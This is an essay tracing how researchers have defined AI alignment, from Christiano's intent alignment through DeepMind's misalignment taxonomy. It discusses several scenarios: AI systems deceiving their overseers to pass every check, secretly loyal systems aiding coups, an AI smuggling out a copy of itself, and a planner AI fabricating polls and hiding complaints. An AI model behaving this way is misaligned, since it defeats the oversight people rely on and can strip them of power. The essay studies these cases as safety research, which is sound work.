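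He made the same argument about the later steps. An aligned chief executive would tell the board what was happening and ask for its help, since the outcome would also be a disaster for the machines' goals. If food and oxygen were running short, aligned machines would work as hard to secure them as they do to secure electricity for factories. Critch's text also suggests misalignment, because it describes the companies' true objectives as opaque networks of parameters, tuned in the early days of the software boom to produce good business results.

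Christiano accepted that companies which save and invest more will gain on those that spend money on people. He thought the effect was far too slow to matter. Suppose that everyone else saves 99% of their income and one person saves 95%. He estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, this person's share of it would have fallen by about half. In a simple model, where each fortune grows in proportion to the rate at which its owner saves, the person's share is multiplied by

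$$10{,}000^{\,(0.95/0.99)\,-\,1} \approx 0.69$$

so it falls by only about 31%. Keeping people alive and comfortable would cost a tiny part of such an economy.

Carl Shulman made a similar argument about governments. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China produce about two fifths of the world's output, and the AI industry is even more concentrated. These powers already regulate companies for reasons much less serious than human extinction. If their AI advisers were aligned well enough not to lie about an approaching catastrophe, the advisers would warn the leaders that everyone, including them, was about to die. He thought the leaders would then act as they have with nuclear weapons, which they have not used against one another, rather than as they have with the climate. He granted that the United States and China might still wreck the world by knowingly taking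 enormous risks.

So the AI systems in this story fail together only if they don't warn their owners, or if the owners hear the warning and cannot agree to stop. In the river example, each farmer's AI can explain exactly how the water will run out, so the farmers lose the river only if they fail to make or keep an agreement.

### Critch's answer

Critch said he had meant the story as a failure to agree, and should have written "bargaining failure" in more places. He then described the decision missing from the story. At first the board meets the automated chief executive regularly and corrects it. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the chief executive to go ahead without them. The chief executive warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, and the board replies that "done is better than perfect". Every board wishes the others would stop doing this,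 but none can safely stop alone.

In this version, the AI is honest and obedient, and the board knowingly gives up some control. Critch thought of alignment as a matter of degree. Each board accepts a little less alignment each year, and nobody becomes better able to reverse the process.

Christiano did not accept that such an AI was aligned. He considered it a "paradigm example of being misaligned" if it keeps the board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants, or does good things only when somebody can check. The disagreement comes partly from the ambiguity in "what *H* wants". The board wants the AI to act without asking, and it also wants to go on living. An AI that follows the instruction to the point of killing the board satisfies the first wish but ignores the second, which is much more important. Under the 2018 definition, the AI would count as aligned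 only if it didn't understand what it was doing.

Another commenter pointed out that real companies try to maximize their share price, which is not the same as benefiting their shareholders, who also drink the water those companies pollute. If the operator is the company rather than its shareholders, software can serve the operator faithfully and still harm every shareholder. This supports Critch's story without requiring the software to disobey, although the shareholders would still have to tolerate the harm.

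Critch also tried to explain why the most ruthless companies would win. In his scenario, a subculture that cares only about production grows up inside one country and makes it more productive, so a rival country copies it. The producers in both countries then cooperate with one another better than the countries do. Christiano asked for an example, because he could not see why American manufacturers would share their methods with Chinese ones when they would do better by selling them. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. But people with aligned AI could make such deals too, so the example doesn't explain why the most ruthless companies would win.

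A different story fits Christiano's definition better. Another participant imagined two countries that let AI systems run their defense. The systems are trying to do what their operators want, but they are bad at bargaining. Each threatens to retaliate automatically because it believes this is the safest policy, and it persuades its government of this. A crisis triggers both threats, and everyone dies in a war that is over before anyone can intervene. Shulman thought this unlikely because such capable systems should be able to forecast the danger, but intent alignment does not guarantee that competence.

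Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would race each other into extinction this century, each gradually giving up control over its technology. He estimated at most about a 3% chance that a single power would take over the world. He wanted the next researcher who cared about extinction to work on cooperation rather than alignment, because technology companies already had strong reasons to make their systems obey. He told Christiano that he was not asking him to stop his own work on alignment.

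Shah reviewed the exchange in his newsletter, together with a story that Christiano published a week after Critch's. Christiano's story, like the first scenario in his 2019 post, ends with AI systems that can use deception to get past every check people put on them. Shah found it quite similar to Critch's. He thought that coordination failures and misaligned AI systems made both stories much more plausible, and that removing either problem would make them implausible. He guessed that one more technical researcher would do more good by working on intent alignment, but that the researcher's own interests mattered more. Critch enthusiastically agreed with this last point.

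Shah's judgment fits the production web, in which the final steps need machines that act against their owners. It fits the war between two countries less well, because the machines in that story fail through incompetence. Both stories show that intent alignment isn't enough, which Christiano had already said in 2018, but not that it is a bad goal. His disagreement with Critch was about how much of the danger it would remove.

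### Gradual disempowerment

In January 2025, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, including Krueger, developed this concern in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argued that people could permanently lose their influence over society through a long series of small improvements in AI, without a sudden seizure of power. The outcome resembles the "whimper" in Christiano's 2019 post, but the explanation is different.

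They argue that large institutions serve people because people vote, choose what to buy, and do the work institutions need done. The need for human workers keeps institutions roughly in line with human interests even where nobody planned it. If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, that need disappears.

Most people live on wages. As AI takes over their jobs, workers receive a smaller share of total income, so companies have less reason to make what workers want to buy. A state depends on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. A government that can tax automated companies and rely on automated police has less to fear from a strike or a mass protest. Countries that depend on oil revenue often have a milder version of this problem. Culture, too, has needed people to create it and pass it on, so a set of ideas that ruined everyone who held it would tend to die out with them. Ideas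 that AI systems produce and spread depend less on people to survive, which could make value corruption more likely.

Each of these changes can make the others worse. Companies that no longer need workers can pay for political campaigns and media that favor further automation, and a government that depends on those companies for revenue is unlikely to stop them.

Christiano's and Shulman's replies from 2021 also apply here. People still have votes and property when the process begins, and aligned AI advisers could tell them where it is heading. People could then secure their position early, for example by giving every citizen a share in the automated companies. Christiano's calculation also suggests that people who own capital could keep most of their influence for a very long time.

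These replies are weaker than they were against the production web. Shulman relied on leaders wanting to save their own lives, but a head of state may benefit greatly from a process in which ordinary citizens lose their influence. The calculation about savings offers little to people who live only on their wages. A warning also doesn't help much once the people who receive it can no longer strike or win an election.

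The argument still depends on three assumptions. AI must be able to replace people in nearly every role that gives them power, including the police and the army. Institutions must serve people mainly because they depend on them, rather than because of law or habit. And people must fail to arrange lasting protections while they still can. If all three assumptions hold, the process could go ahead even if each AI was trying to do what its operator wanted. The argument therefore seriously challenges the idea that intent alignment is sufficient. It gives no reason to build AI that ignores its operators, because such AI would weaken people's influence even faster.

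### Coups by people with loyal AI

In the stories so far, nobody wants the result. Kosoy had described another possibility in her comments on Critch's ranking, in which researchers learn to align AI with individual users but not with society as a whole. A small minority could then gain absolute power and abuse it.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organization Forethought, examined this danger in detail. Anyone who seizes a country today needs the cooperation of many people. Soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can resign or leak the plan. AI systems that can do these jobs would remove the need for that cooperation, so a very small group, or even one person, might carry out a coup in an established democracy.

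The report describes three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to him. The head of an AI company could build systems that are secretly loyal to him, sell them to the army, and later have them turn against the government. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it for strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design until nobody could resist them.

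These cases differ in what they imply for intent alignment. The head of state's robots are trying to do exactly what their operator wants, and that is why they are dangerous. If the methods for aligning AI did not work, he could not trust the robots with his plan. The robots with a secret loyalty are aligned with the man who built them but not with the army that believes it is their operator. From the army's point of view, this is an ordinary failure of intent alignment, and a test that could detect hidden aims would help prevent it. In the last case, the main problem is that other people have no comparable AI.

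The argument requires AI good enough to replace the people whose cooperation a coup now needs, and somebody in the right position who wants to attempt one. It doesn't require machines with aims of their own or a competition that no one can stop. Better coordination may not prevent a coup, since the plotters may already coordinate very well. When Kosoy raised the possibility, Christiano asked why a group that powerful would choose to use techniques for aligning AI with society. Somebody would have to require those techniques before the group became powerful.

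Davidson and colleagues recommended that developers set and enforce rules against such misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their most capable AI with several independent parties. Governments could also buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. Most of these measures are compatible with intent alignment, because they concern who operates the AI and what each operator can do.

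A rule that AI must refuse to help with a coup goes further. A robot that refuses a president's order to arrest the judges of the supreme court isn't trying to do what the president wants. It could still count as intent aligned if its operator is the state and the law determines what the state wants, but somebody has to decide that before the president gives the order.

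## The dispute over the word, and the turn from subproblem to rival goal

After OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, some users began to think of "alignment" as whatever made the chatbot refuse their requests. In December Christiano published *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications* to separate alignment from this use of it. He feared that companies would present very cautious, inoffensive chatbots as the main successes of alignment. People annoyed by those chatbots might then turn against all alignment research, including work meant to stop AI from causing an irreversible catastrophe, a risk he put at around 10–20%.

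He now described alignment as building AI systems that are trying to do what their *designer* wants, whereas in 2018 he had written "operator". If a chatbot declines to write a sex scene because its designer prefers it to decline, it counts as aligned under the new wording, but not under the old one if the customer who asked for the scene is the operator.

Christiano argued that solving the technical problem would let each developer decide whether its systems write sexual content or comment on politics. Customers could then choose between those systems, and legislators could restrict them. As an alignment researcher, he took no side in those decisions, but he did want to influence the decision whether to deploy a system with a significant risk of killing everyone.

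One reader thought the backlash had already begun. Stability AI had retrained its image generator, Stable Diffusion 2.0, on data without sexual content, and the reader knew of someone who had bought an expensive machine just to train a different version. Another reader complained that "alignment" had quietly come to mean making AI express the correct politics. Christiano replied that even for ChatGPT, honesty and helpfulness mattered more than politics to the people doing the work.

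A commenter who worried that a few large developers might gain enormous power asked a harder question, which was why anyone should work on AI that obeys its designers instead of AI that tries to satisfy humanity's overall values. Christiano doubted that anyone could find a technique that served all of humanity but could not serve a small part of it. He is probably right about the technique, but this doesn't settle whom developers will choose to serve. In *Existential AI Safety is NOT separate from near-term applications*, Casper accepted Christiano's point about a backlash but disagreed that the two are separate.

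### The search for the original meaning

In February 2023 David Krueger, Critch's co-author on *ARCHES*, posted a short note about a confusion among researchers, who often used "alignment" to mean existential safety, his term for the whole effort to keep AI from causing human extinction. Krueger wanted to reserve the word for intent alignment, though he admitted it was somewhat vague whether the intent was the designer's or the user's.

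Krueger thought the wider usage made alignment look like the only way to prevent extinction. Governments and technical work on checking whether a system deserves trust can also reduce the danger. Even perfect intent alignment might not be enough. If everyone woke up a million times smarter tomorrow, Krueger thought, the world might end by noon. He also suspected that a moderate improvement in alignment might mainly increase the demand for AI, much as Critch had argued about product releases.

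In the comments, Wei Dai and Christiano resumed their argument of 2018 about what the word had meant in the first place. Dai wanted people to return to the broad meaning, and blamed most of the confusion on Christiano's narrower one, though he thought Christiano had probably not meant to cause it. Christiano answered that early writers had mostly used the narrow meaning already. They relied on these texts:

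| Text | Dai's case for a broad meaning | Christiano's case for a narrow one |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's research agenda, 2014 | | An "aligned" system is one that reliably pursues beneficial goals |
| Arbital's article, 2015 | It covers all research on making advanced AI produce good outcomes | It also speaks of pointing the AI in the right direction |
| A talk by Yudkowsky, 2016 | It predates Christiano's use of the word for his blog | It is about giving a machine the right utility function |
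| Christiano's call for proposals | Aligned systems "robustly advance human interests" | |
| A post by Vladimir Slepnev, 2017 | It includes research on social, economic and political issues | It is about AI having goals that match humanity's |

Christiano at first thought the Arbital article came after his own usage. The site showed no dates, and the Internet Archive had not saved the page until late 2017. He then accepted that the article came first, but still thought its definition "extremely bad". Almost everyone who works on AI believes that their work will help it produce good outcomes, so the definition would include AI ethics, the fair distribution of AI's benefits, and even making AI more capable. He doubted that many people at the time would have used "value alignment" to describe teaching an AI about politics so that it doesn't start a war by accident. He added that anyone who defined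 the word so broadly could hardly complain when others stretched it.

Dai was right that a broad definition existed before Christiano's, though most of these texts are, as Christiano said, about an AI's goals, with little on its competence. But that does not make them texts about *intent* alignment. MIRI in 2014 and Slepnev in 2017 wanted AI with goals that are good for humanity, and an AI could have such goals without caring what any particular operator wants. Their usage is narrower than Arbital's but closer to value alignment than to Christiano's April 2018 definition.

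Dai also pointed out that they were having the discussion on the AI Alignment Forum, which would be an odd name if "alignment" meant only intent alignment. He suggested using "AI x-safety", short for existential safety, where the risk of confusion was too great. He saw a fault in that term too, because humanity could survive and still lose most of its potential. Krueger said he hadn't meant to start a historical debate, and that having one was probably not a good use of their time.

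### Aimability and goalcraft

In comments in 2024, Rob Bensinger gave MIRI's side of the history. He said MIRI had coordinated with Stuart Russell to introduce "AI alignment" as a replacement for "Friendly AI". The older term covered the full technical problem of making powerful AI safe, but it sounded as if the only difficulty was giving a machine kind feelings, so MIRI wanted a blander word. Russell, and later Christiano, had something narrower in mind. Bensinger thought that the narrow meaning spread because both men promoted it, and that MIRI had not coordinated well enough with Russell to prevent the clash. His account fits Christiano's later view that he had misunderstood what Bensinger suggested in the 2017 emails.

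Bensinger was replying to someone who thought "aligned" naturally meant having good intentions, and who found it sad to use the word for an AI that might long to murder everyone but know it wouldn't get away with it. Bensinger answered that English already has clearer words for good intentions, such as "well-intentioned", "nice" and "benevolent", and that people who call two countries aligned don't mean that each cares about the other as much as about itself. He had given up on a uniform definition, and asked only that people say "intent alignment" or "outcome alignment" when the difference matters. He thought the idea of outcome alignment was worth keeping, even though it is less precise, because people ultimately care about outcomes.

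A LessWrong user called Roko wanted to drop the word "alignment". In *Alignment as Aimability or as Goalcraft?*, he proposed "aimability" for making AI do what its creator, owner or user intends, whether good or bad, and "goalcraft" for working out which goals would lead to the best outcomes. In informal polls he ran on Twitter, respondents split roughly evenly between these two meanings of "alignment". He gave no figures, and such polls reach only people who happen to see them, but the result fits the disagreement between Dai and Christiano.

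Roko compared the existing usage to having a single academic field for car engines and satellite navigation, even though engineers can build a good engine without knowing where the driver is going. He worried that without a separate word for choosing an AI's goals, researchers would all work on aimability, where they can improve a number and publish a paper, and leave the choice of goals to extremists. His preferred starting point for goalcraft was Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer.

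Aimability is close to intent alignment, but an aimable AI has to do what its owner intends, not merely try to. The comparison with cars assumes that aiming is equally hard whatever the goal. That may be true of some goals, but an AI that aims at what its owner would want after years of reflection has to understand much more about her than one that aims at filling a cauldron.

Neither term replaced "alignment". One reader of *The problem with the word alignment*, an essay from the AI Objectives Institute, suggested that people be more specific instead, since nobody was likely to persuade everyone to change their vocabulary.

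### Herd's case for an AI that follows instructions

Seth Herd, another researcher who writes on LessWrong, thought the goal and the difficulty of aiming at it were closely connected, because some goals are much safer to miss. In May 2024 he argued in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* that the central goal of the first AGIs should be to follow instructions. He contrasted this with what he called value alignment, building an AI that acts on good values of its own without needing anyone's permission.

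Herd called his goal "do what I mean and check". He compared such an AI to a good employee. If her boss asks her to sell more of one product, she doesn't take customers from the company's other product to do it, because she realizes he might not want that. Even if she is quite certain that he longs for a vacation, she won't arrange a month's cover for him without asking. Such an AI learns what people mean by what they say, and leaves them to pursue their deeper wishes themselves. Herd did not even want it to aim at being helpful, since it would then have to decide what counts as help.

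Developers don't have to settle ethics before they switch on such an AI. They can ask about its plans, correct its misunderstandings and tell it to shut down. Herd assumed that AI would take months or years to go from nearly human to superhuman ability, which would give people time to do this. He also claimed that language models already understood what people meant more than 90% of the time, though he cited no measurement.

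Herd admitted that following instructions could be a dangerous goal if an AI took it to extremes. The AI might kill its operator after the first instruction so that nobody could interrupt its work, or seize power so that it could carry out any later order. The goal of obeying future orders also conflicts with an order to shut down, because a machine that is off can't obey anything. Herd thought these problems might rule out the whole approach if AI improved very quickly.

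In September, his *Conflating value alignment and intent alignment is causing confusion* called his goal "personal intent alignment". He thought many disputes about how hard alignment is arose partly because people had different goals in mind. In his view, optimists were impressed that language models follow instructions, while pessimists were thinking of a machine that would run the world according to its own values.

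Herd expected developers to choose personal intent alignment whatever researchers recommended, because people who run AGI projects prefer their own values to the average of humanity's. If obedient AI seems even slightly safer, they can also justify that choice on safety grounds. He did not think this was necessarily good. It would leave power with people, some of them vicious, and the belief that somebody can control a superintelligence would encourage a race for that control. He thought pausing development would probably be wiser.

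Herd used the term differently from Christiano. In 2018, Christiano treated intent alignment as one part of the work that has to go well, which researchers could study while others studied what people ought to want. Herd was writing about the main goal of a finished machine, where a developer has to choose because an AI whose first priority is to obey can't also put its own good values first. He hoped people could later use an obedient AGI to help them build one with good values, so the choice applies mainly to the first AGI.

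By then the history of the term had also become unclear. In his September post, Herd presented both goals as parts of Hubinger's broad definition of intent alignment. In a comment on the post *Intent alignment seems incoherent*, he called Hubinger's definition the original one, although Christiano had used the term more than a year before Hubinger defined it. Herd explained that he used "intent alignment" to mean following a person's short-term instructions as that person intended them.

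### The replies to Herd

Matthew Barnett thought customers would decide the matter. In the comments on *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, he imagined a version of GPT-4 that did whatever was best for humanity instead of what the user requested, and argued that few people would pay for it. Someone objected that people do use search engines that leave out piracy and racism for the sake of wider social values. Barnett answered that such values limit what a search engine will show, but within those limits it still looks for what the user asked for.

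He expected this to continue indefinitely, with many AI services competing to serve many people. Herd thought it would last only until AGI could improve itself, and that somebody would then tell an AGI to work out how to take over the world before a rival's AGI did. Barnett replied that no single agent had ever taken over the world, even as technology became much more powerful, and that compromise would usually be less risky for an AGI than conquest. Herd didn't find the precedent convincing, because human competitors have always had roughly similar abilities and can't redesign their own minds.

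The researcher Steven Byrnes doubted that an obedient AI would make foolish people wiser. Someone who asks which politician to vote for, or whether a safety plan will work, can't easily check the answer. If he doesn't really want to hear bad news, an AI that tries to please him may present the answer he likes as the truth. Byrnes believed that protecting the world from rogue AGI would require drastic and unpopular steps. Either unusually wise people would have to order an obedient AI to take them, or an AI with good values would have to take them without asking. He leaned toward the second option more than Herd did, but thought researchers should work on both.

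Another commenter considered value alignment impossible even in theory. People with different experiences end up with different values, so there may be no fixed set of "true" values to give a machine. Christiano had similar doubts about utility functions when he designed iterated amplification. The problem is less serious for an AI that follows today's instructions, but it comes back whenever the AI has to guess what its user would say about a new situation.

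Several people thought Herd had drawn too sharp a line. An AI that follows instructions becomes safer and more useful as it acquires common sense about what people mean. One reader of the September post argued that if this process continued far enough, the AI would be serving its operator's deepest values, and that the operator could be humanity as a whole. Herd later agreed that there was a continuum, but he thought humanity's wishes would never be as specific as one person's order to shut down, the order that matters most when an AI has misunderstood something.

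*Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also treats intent alignment as one of two competing goals, but prefers the other one, alignment with values that society chooses democratically. Its central claim is that

$$P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{intent-aligned AGI}) \gg P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{societally aligned AGI})$$

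Herd could accept this and still recommend instruction-following, because the comparison leaves out how likely each attempt is to succeed. Suppose that a failed attempt at either goal always ends in catastrophe. Developers who aim for obedience succeed 80% of the time, but people then misuse the obedient AI catastrophically in 20% of cases. Those who aim for good values succeed only 40% of the time, but the result is then 98% safe. The total risks are

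$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.2 = 36\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.02 \approx 61\%$$

With these invented numbers, obedience is the better choice. If the chance of catastrophic misuse were 60% instead of 20%, the risk from obedient AI would rise to 68%, and good values would be better. Herd and his critics therefore disagreed about two quantities that none of them had measured: how much harder it is to give an AI good values, and how badly people would behave with an AI that obeys them.

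### A landlord and his tenant

The 2018 and 2024 meanings differ most clearly when an operator wants something harmful. Suppose a landlord tells his AI to shut off an elderly tenant's heating in January so that she will move out. He might be ashamed of this if he thought about it properly, or he might never regret it.

| | He would be ashamed on reflection | He would never regret it |
|---|---|---|
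| **Instruction-following AI (Herd, 2024)** | It asks whether he means it, then obeys | It asks whether he means it, then obeys |
| **Intent-aligned AI (Christiano, 2018)** | It tries to keep him from doing something he doesn't really want | It shuts off the heating |
| **Value-aligned AI** | It refuses | It refuses |

The middle row uses Christiano's idealized sense of "what *H* wants". An AI that knows the landlord would be ashamed and shuts off the heating anyway is not trying to do what he wants in that sense. If it honestly believes he would not be ashamed, it may obey and still count as aligned.

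The corrigible AI that Christiano described in 2017 would behave much more like Herd's. In 2022 he accepted that people would want their AI to do some things he would dislike, but he still thought this was better than AI that nobody can control.

Herd and Christiano agree about the structure of the goal. Herd wanted an AI whose aim is a pointer to another person's goals, which is the same idea as Christiano's de dicto reading. But Herd's AI would follow what that person says and means today, while Christiano's would follow what that person would want if they understood themselves better.

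The bottom row is clearly best for the tenant, as long as the AI's judgment is good. But suppose the landlord has smelled gas and wants the boiler off at once. An AI that acts on its own low opinion of him may suspect another trick and leave it running, whereas he can correct Herd's instruction-following AI with one sentence. Following instructions therefore makes an AI safer when its own judgment is wrong, but more dangerous when its owner is wrong.

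Herd's AI might also refuse the original order if its developer had told it never to help customers break the law. That would protect the tenant, but the AI would then be following the developer's instructions, so she would have no such protection if the developer wanted her out.

### The usage by 2026

In a later post, *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, Herd was less confident that instruction-following would be easy but more confident that developers would choose it. He thought it was already their main goal in practice. One reader asked whether an operator could just tell a superintelligent AI to do the right thing. If so, a single order would turn an obedient AI into one that acts on its own judgment. The operator could still cancel the order, but only if the AI's judgment allowed it to keep listening.

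Critics have continued to reject the goal itself. One argued in a later forum discussion that value alignment would solve the problem of governing AI, while obedient superintelligence would make that problem almost impossible to solve, because somebody has to decide who gives the orders. Another thought that even ordinary assistants would soon need good values. This critic expected that as AI becomes more capable, people will find more ways to ask for things that hurt others than any list of forbidden requests could cover, so the AI will have to weigh the harm itself.

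At least four posts from 2026 link to the 2018 text *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*. One, from August, proposes tests for the OpenAI model that hacked Hugging Face. Another, from July, according to its title, gives a real-life example of an aligned system killing hundreds of people. Christiano's definition has always allowed for this, though it sounds like a contradiction if "aligned" means good or safe.

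Krueger, too, has changed how he explains the term. In 2023 he defined intent alignment as getting AI to *try* to do what people want. In his 2026 newsletter, *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, it means that the AI behaves as intended, while value alignment means that it acts according to a person's values. His example of intent alignment is a translation app, which only has to translate when somebody asks it to. He still says elsewhere in the newsletter that alignment concerns what an AI wants and not what it can do, so he now uses both meanings.

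He was more worried that developers call a model aligned when they mean only that it seems aligned to them. He called the problem of confirming that it really is aligned the assurance problem, and thought this might be much harder than alignment. A person who hands an AI "the keys to the kingdom" may not get them back if its values turn out slightly wrong.

Krueger also expected that AI that waits for instructions would become less popular. An assistant that guesses what its user would want next, and does it, saves more time than one that stops after every command, so people may prefer it even if they can't be sure it is trustworthy. Barnett could still be right that customers will buy AI that serves them and not humanity. But Herd's safeguard was that the AI would check before it acted, and checking takes up the customer's time.

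## Developer intent in the laboratories' safety documents

Companies that build AI have to decide whose wishes their models should serve, and their safety documents often define alignment by reference to the company itself. In 2022 Christiano similarly wrote "designer" where he had earlier written "operator". The most detailed example from a company is *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing AGI from seriously harming humanity.

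Its lead author is Rohin Shah, who had read Christiano's 2018 post as a proposal to separate motivation from competence. His co-authors include Alex Turner, who joined the same discussion, and Zachary Kenton and Tom Everitt, who wrote about the "intent alignment problem" in 2021. Shah and his co-authors cite a later paper by Richard Ngo and colleagues, rather than Christiano, for their definition of misalignment. The paper's link to the 2018 debate is therefore well documented, but it rests on people who took part in that debate rather than on the source cited for the definition.

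### Four kinds of risk

Shah and colleagues group risks by the kind of remedy they need. The main criterion is who, if anyone, intends harm, because a hostile user calls for different defenses from a hostile AI.

| Risk | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately gets the AI to cause harm, against the developer's intent | A hacker uses the AI to attack a country's infrastructure |
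| Misalignment | The AI knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent | The AI gives answers that it knows are wrong but that its overseers cannot fault |
| Mistakes | The AI causes harm without knowing it, through a short series of outputs | The AI overloads a power line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance |
| Structural risks | Many people, organizations or AI systems cause harm together, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it | People gradually hand over political and economic decisions to AI |

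The groups can overlap. For example, a misaligned AI might recruit a criminal to help it smuggle out a copy of itself, which would combine misalignment with misuse. Shah and colleagues also do not claim that the groups cover everything.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that "misalignment" in this sense covers only part of what earlier writers had discussed under alignment. They class most failures involving many people and many AI systems, the subject of Critch and Krueger's work, as structural risks. They do the same with the danger that people will lock in their values by relying on the same AI assistant for moral decisions, which is close to Dai's value corruption. Like Christiano, they give these problems a separate name and set them aside, explaining that structural risks often need new norms or institutions, which are hard for an AI developer to provide.

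DeepMind's definition of misalignment is narrower than Christiano's in one respect, because it requires harm. The assistant who buys oranges to earn a commission fails Christiano's test. But as long as *H* wants oranges, the assistant harms nobody, so its behavior would not count as misaligned under DeepMind's definition.

Shah and colleagues come closer to Christiano's concern with motives when they say that training should produce a model that pursues the goal its developers intend. This is still nearer to the de re reading than to the de dicto reading he chose, because a model could have the intended goal without caring what its developers want. It might then keep that goal after they changed their minds.

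### What the AI "knows"

Shah and colleagues' definition of misalignment depends on when an AI "knows" that it is causing harm, and they use "knows" very broadly. In their more exact version, an AI's behavior is misaligned if it causes harm for *intrinsic reasons* that its designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the AI could in principle predict, so it must be present somewhere in the model or in the process that trained it. A factor qualifies if researchers could train a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity, to detect it, even if the model cannot put it into words.

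An extrinsic reason is one that lies outside the AI. For example, if an AI tells a joke about death to a user at a funeral that nobody told it about, the joke is a mistake. But if a lending model rejects applicants because some part of it responds to their ethnicity, its behavior is misaligned, even if the model has no plan to discriminate.

This version avoids the word "trying", which Christiano had left vague, but it also classifies some cases differently. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI that trades stocks. In training, it earns rewards for making money and loses them only when its overseers catch it trading on inside information. It may come to honestly believe that its trades are legitimate. If it was sincerely trying to do what its operator wanted, Christiano would say that it had made a moral error, but DeepMind would call it misaligned because the error comes from its training.

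The same test answers Kosoy's question about the commuter who always arrives early for her train, without anyone having to decide whether the system is really trying to help her. If the system delays her trains, the reason is intrinsic, because the false assumption that people are good at getting what they want is part of the system.

The new boundary is also hard to apply, because many factual errors, like misaligned behavior, have causes inside a model. DeepMind's example of a present-day mistake is an AI that took a joke seriously and recommended glue to keep the cheese on a pizza. The same advice would look misaligned if a probe had shown that the model represented the joke as sarcasm but gave the advice anyway. Researchers therefore have to find out what information a model contains, which may be as hard as finding out what it is trying to do.

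Shah and colleagues chose this definition partly because it suggests informed oversight as a remedy. Christiano had used that phrase in 2016 for a similar problem. If overseers knew everything the AI knew when it produced an output, and always judged the output correctly, they could rule out misalignment but not mistakes. For example, an AI might design a new compound with destructive properties that neither it nor anyone else had foreseen.

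### The city planner

In another of DeepMind's scenarios, an AI helps plan a city. It gives every neighborhood the same layout, invents polls that show public support, and hides the complaints it receives. It knows most people would dislike the plan, but believes they would agree if they knew better.

DeepMind counts this as misalignment. The case is less clear under Christiano's definition, because a sincere city planner might be the kind of AI that he called "aligned" but not "corrigible". Shah and colleagues also suggest a less innocent explanation, that the AI knows people would object even if they had all the relevant information. In that case, the AI is misaligned by both definitions.

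DeepMind's definition therefore includes part of what Christiano called corrigibility, at least if the developer does not want its models to deceive people for their own good. Shah and colleagues also discuss training an AI to tell users what it is doing, to check with them before taking important and irreversible actions, and to pause if they react badly. They present these as design choices that may make a system safer but have drawbacks.

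### Motivation and competence again

Misalignment and mistakes correspond closely to the two halves of Shah's motivation-competence split. Mistakes come from a lack of ability or information, so making an AI more capable does much to prevent them, but it can make misalignment more dangerous. Shah and colleagues worry most about deceptive alignment, in which an AI knows that its long-term goal differs from what people want and deliberately disempowers them to achieve it. An AI can do this only once it can plan well.

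DeepMind's plan covers misalignment but not mistakes, so it relies on Shah's 2018 judgment that motivation is the more urgent half. Shah and colleagues point out that ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, has made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and they expect it to work for AI too. Developers can keep AI away from decisions with extreme stakes, check its actions before it carries them out, or release it in stages.

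They allow for two main exceptions. An AI doing original research might invent something terrible without realizing it, and competition might push armies to use AI where a single mistake could be catastrophic. The first exception is large because the laboratories want AI to do original research.

They also warn that splitting a task into deeply nested parts may cause more mistakes, because an AI working on one part may not know what the whole is for. They compare this to the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which came after senior managers did not take concerns from lower down seriously enough. Iterated amplification depends on splitting tasks in this way, so a team of copies that all mean well could fail for the same reason.

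Value corruption is harder to classify. A well-meaning AI that persuades one person that strangers don't matter has probably made a mistake, but if millions of such conversations change a society over decades, the harm is structural. DeepMind's plan excludes both kinds of harm. But if training had rewarded the AI for changing people's minds, the harm would have an intrinsic reason and would count as misalignment. DeepMind's definition of misalignment therefore includes part of the problem that Christiano had separated from alignment.

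### When the developer is the danger

DeepMind's definitions of misuse and misalignment both depend on what the developer intends. When the landlord tells his AI to shut off an elderly tenant's heating, DeepMind would call this misuse, provided the developer objects. Read literally, its definition of misalignment could also cover the AI's part, since an AI that understands the order is knowingly causing harm its developer doesn't want. DeepMind would presumably still treat the case as misuse, because the bad intent is the landlord's.

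Separating misuse from misalignment is useful because a method that reduces one can increase the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely. They think that alignment need not have this effect in principle, but that good governance seems essential in practice.

None of the four groups clearly covers a developer who means harm. If the head of an AI company seizes power with robots that are secretly loyal to him, the robots do what their developer intended, so this is neither misuse nor misalignment. The harm is deliberate, so it is not a mistake or a structural risk either. DeepMind's definition could cover the case if "the developer" means the company and its official policies rather than the man who runs it.

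### OpenAI's changing definitions

In August 2022 Jan Leike and colleagues wrote, in OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research*, that they wanted AGI to be "aligned with human values and follow human intent". These two goals conflict whenever someone intends something cruel. Leike and his colleagues deferred the question of whom AI should be aligned with. In July 2023, when Leike and Ilya Sutskever announced OpenAI's "Superalignment" team, they stated the problem in terms of intent alone, asking how to ensure that AI systems much smarter than people follow human intent.

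Both texts alter Christiano's framing, which concerned what an AI is trying to do, because an AI can follow a person's intent for any number of reasons. They are closer to the question about behavior that Leike and his colleagues at DeepMind had asked in 2018, and Leike is the documented link between that question and the two texts. He had also worked with Christiano on InstructGPT, and other OpenAI researchers had started from Christiano's definition when they tested Codex, so Christiano plausibly influenced both texts as well.

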